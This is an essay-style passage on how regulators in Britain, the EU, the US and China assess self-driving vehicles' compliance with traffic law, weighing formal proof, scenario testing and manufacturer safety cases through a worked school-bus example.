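Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is unusually explicit about rule-following. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament thus accepted that some violations will happen, but it did not specify how low the risk must be or whether parking on a yellow line counts as much as running a red light.

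The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which has to aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions had considered that standard and two others: a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and one who is safer than average. Some respondents to their consultation thought all three were too low, according to the Scottish Law Commission.

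A company has to submit each vehicle for authorisation and then take responsibility for how it drives. Before the Act, the UK government said this company could be the vehicle's manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between them. If its vehicles break traffic rules, the authorities can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. Most of the scheme still needed detailed regulations when Gardner wrote in July 2026.

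The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. They limit most uses to 1,500 new vehicles of each type a year. A manufacturer seeking approval from Germany's authority, the KBA, first needs a certificate for its safety management system, according to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the regulation supplements its performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own documents because these systems are complex.

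Unlike the UN texts, the EU regulation gives an indicative numerical limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same arithmetic as for miles, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this limit. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would take more than two years to drive that long.

In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the limit of 1,500 for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a top speed of 30 km/h for them and lists test scenarios, including some for traffic rules. In one, the car must wait to leave a parking space while a vehicle with the right of way drives past. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests. Testing rule by rule is practical in a car park, where only a few rules apply.

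Public roads have more traffic rules, and these differ between countries. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft of the EU regulation for this reason. If a car could drive in a second country, ETSC thought an auditor should do more than read the documents on that country's traffic rules. It wanted tests on that country's roads, including one of whether the car recognises that it has crossed the border and adapts. This request seems modest, since a mistake about which country's law applies would make every later check use the wrong formulas.

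In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no fine, but the company must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. The notices create an official record of violations even when nobody crashes, although, as with traffic tickets, the record includes only what an officer sees.

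NHTSA is also updating its federal guidance on automated driving systems, which may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. The guidance will be voluntary, and NHTSA is taking comments until at least July 2027.

China goes further than the others in listing what an ADS should do. Its researchers presented the UN with a method for testing traffic-rule compliance, with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. The method uses simulation, closed test sites and real roads. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721, came out on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Before that, a Chinese representative told the UN that the national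 rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

A long list of criteria makes it easier for an outsider to see what an authority tested. But each criterion still needs scenarios in which the rule matters, and 398 criteria would not cover a conflict between two rules unless somebody had thought to test those rules together.

None of these authorities requires formal proof. A manufacturer can include one in a safety case, but the rules do not specify how much weight assessors should give it or whether it can replace any test, so a company that has to run the tests anyway has little reason to pay for a proof.

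### Proof in trains and aircraft

Railways give proof a clearer role. EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal proof at its two most demanding safety levels. A developer that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify what it did instead. (A successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.)

The best-known example is Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety software in a language called B. They started with a mathematical specification, added detail in stages until they had a program, and proved at each stage that the new version satisfied the previous one. This took about 27,800 proofs for some 86,000 lines of code. The developers reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved software.

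Aviation regulators accept formal proof in place of some tests. DO-333, published in 2011, is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It requires the developer to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption in the analysis. Airbus had already used proofs in place of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, for part of the A380's software. Some testing is always needed, because a proof about a program does not show that the aircraft's computer runs it correctly.

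ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in cars, recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels but doesn't give it the stronger rating of "highly recommended." The standard doesn't cover traffic law.

Formal proof is much easier for train software than for self-driving vehicles. Signals and track equipment supply the trains' positions, trains don't overtake each other, and a train that detects a fault can usually stop where it is. The software doesn't have to recognise a child behind a parked van. Proof is also easier for aircraft software because engineers have already written its requirements precisely. In both industries, proof covers the step from known facts to a decision or command.

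An authority could offer car manufacturers the same arrangement for that one step. Proof that the planning software obeys a rule when given correct facts could replace some of the scenario testing for that rule, provided that the manufacturer lists the assumptions and explains how the car checks them. The authority would still require tests of perception and of the whole vehicle.

The bargain would exclude end-to-end systems unless they had a separate monitor that engineers could prove correct. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider requirements for end-to-end systems. Its paper lists ways in which they are difficult to assess, including how hard it is to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

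### A safety case for stopping at a school bus

A small safety case helps show how much a proof would contribute. Suppose a company claims that its taxis illegally pass a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, and that it will find out when they do. This claim rests on five narrower claims. The failure rates in the table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failures per 10,000 encounters |
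|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the law of each state | Review by lawyers; comparison with cases that officials have already judged | 1 |
| The taxi perceives the bus and its signals in time | Staged tests and recorded encounters, including low sun and a hidden stop arm | 5 |
| Given correct facts, the taxi never decides to pass | Formal proof or a verified monitor, rechecked for every release | 0 |
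| If the taxi is unsure, its fallback is safe | Proof that it waits for an answer; tests of remote workers with recorded scenes | 2 |
| The company detects and reports every violation | Comparison of its own log with the cameras on school buses | – |

Some of this evidence already exists, such as the Austin school district's recordings of drivers passing its buses. A company could run the formula on those recordings and examine every case in which the result differs from the officials' judgment. This would test the drafting choices about painted medians and jammed stop arms.

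The figure for the fallback, two failures in 10,000 encounters, assumes that the taxi asks a remote worker in 2% of encounters and that the worker wrongly says it may go in 1% of those.

An illegal pass needs at least one of the first four sub-claims to fail, so its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs:

`P(illegal pass) ≤ P(wrong formula) + P(missed signals) + P(wrong decision) + P(unsafe fallback)`

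This holds even if the failures are related, which makes it safer than multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards. Here the sum is eight in 10,000, so the evidence doesn't support the claim of one in 10,000, even though the company has a flawless proof of the decision.

Seven of the eight failures result from wrong information, either a missed signal or a wrong answer from a remote worker, and no proof covers these errors. Suppose the company allots half of its permitted failures to perception, which allows one perception failure in 20,000 encounters. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would need about 60,000 encounters in which the taxi missed nothing, and the staged encounters would have to resemble those on real streets.

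The proof is still worth having. The fault in Waymo's recall report belongs in the third row, because the taxi had stopped for the bus and then decided to move. A company that reran the proof for every release could have caught this fault before any taxi encountered a bus, even though the perception tests would still have passed.

The fifth sub-claim lets an authority test the others after approval. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week. At the claimed rate, it should pass one illegally about every five weeks. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more illegal passes in a given week would be about one in 870. An authority could write into the approval that after three in a week, the company must suspend the service on school routes until it finds the cause. The authority and the company would have to agree on that trigger beforehand, because afterwards the company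 could argue that it had been unlucky.

Adding up the failures works only if the list of ways to fail is complete. If a brake fault lets a taxi parked for the night roll forward past a bus, none of the rows covers the violation.

### When manufacturers supply the evidence

The company seeking approval would supply most of the evidence in such a case. It runs the simulations, chooses most of the scenarios and writes the argument. Critics object that a well-organised file may tell an auditor more about the company's skill at documentation than about the vehicle's safety.

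In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, even though a safety case completed the year before was supposed to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that an independent adviser had still signed the work off. Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A company whose self-driving vehicles have covered 100 million miles could easily make the same mistake.

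Defenders of safety cases can reply that fixed tests have failed too. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An ADS that has learned to drive well in a published set of scenarios might similarly drive worse outside them, without anyone intending it. A safety case at least makes the manufacturer explain why its evidence is sufficient, and the authority can ask for tests that the manufacturer didn't expect.

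That reply depends on a capable and demanding authority. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer might therefore look for the least demanding authority, and other countries would have to decide how far to trust that authority's approval.

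The new texts also contain gaps that an undemanding authority could overlook. Britain's experts found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. They also listed a definition of "critical occurrence" as logically inconsistent. Writing these clauses in formal logic would probably have revealed such faults, so formal methods could help regulators draft rules even if manufacturers never use them.

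The draft guidance on testing how an ADS falls back when it can't continue is also vague. The rules require "sufficient" tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed explaining "sufficient" in terms of the scope of the tests. The proposal would remove references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. The right number varies with the system, but without statistical guidance a manufacturer could test 20 alert volunteers, find that all took over in time, and learn almost nothing about the one driver in 100 who is asleep.

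Formal proof partly addresses the complaint about manufacturers' evidence, because an authority can check a proof itself. The authority can't repeat 100 million miles of driving, but it can run a proof checker on its own computer, often in minutes, and read the proof's assumptions. It still has to trust the manufacturer that the proved model matches the software in the car. To check that, it would need access to the code and staff who can read it.
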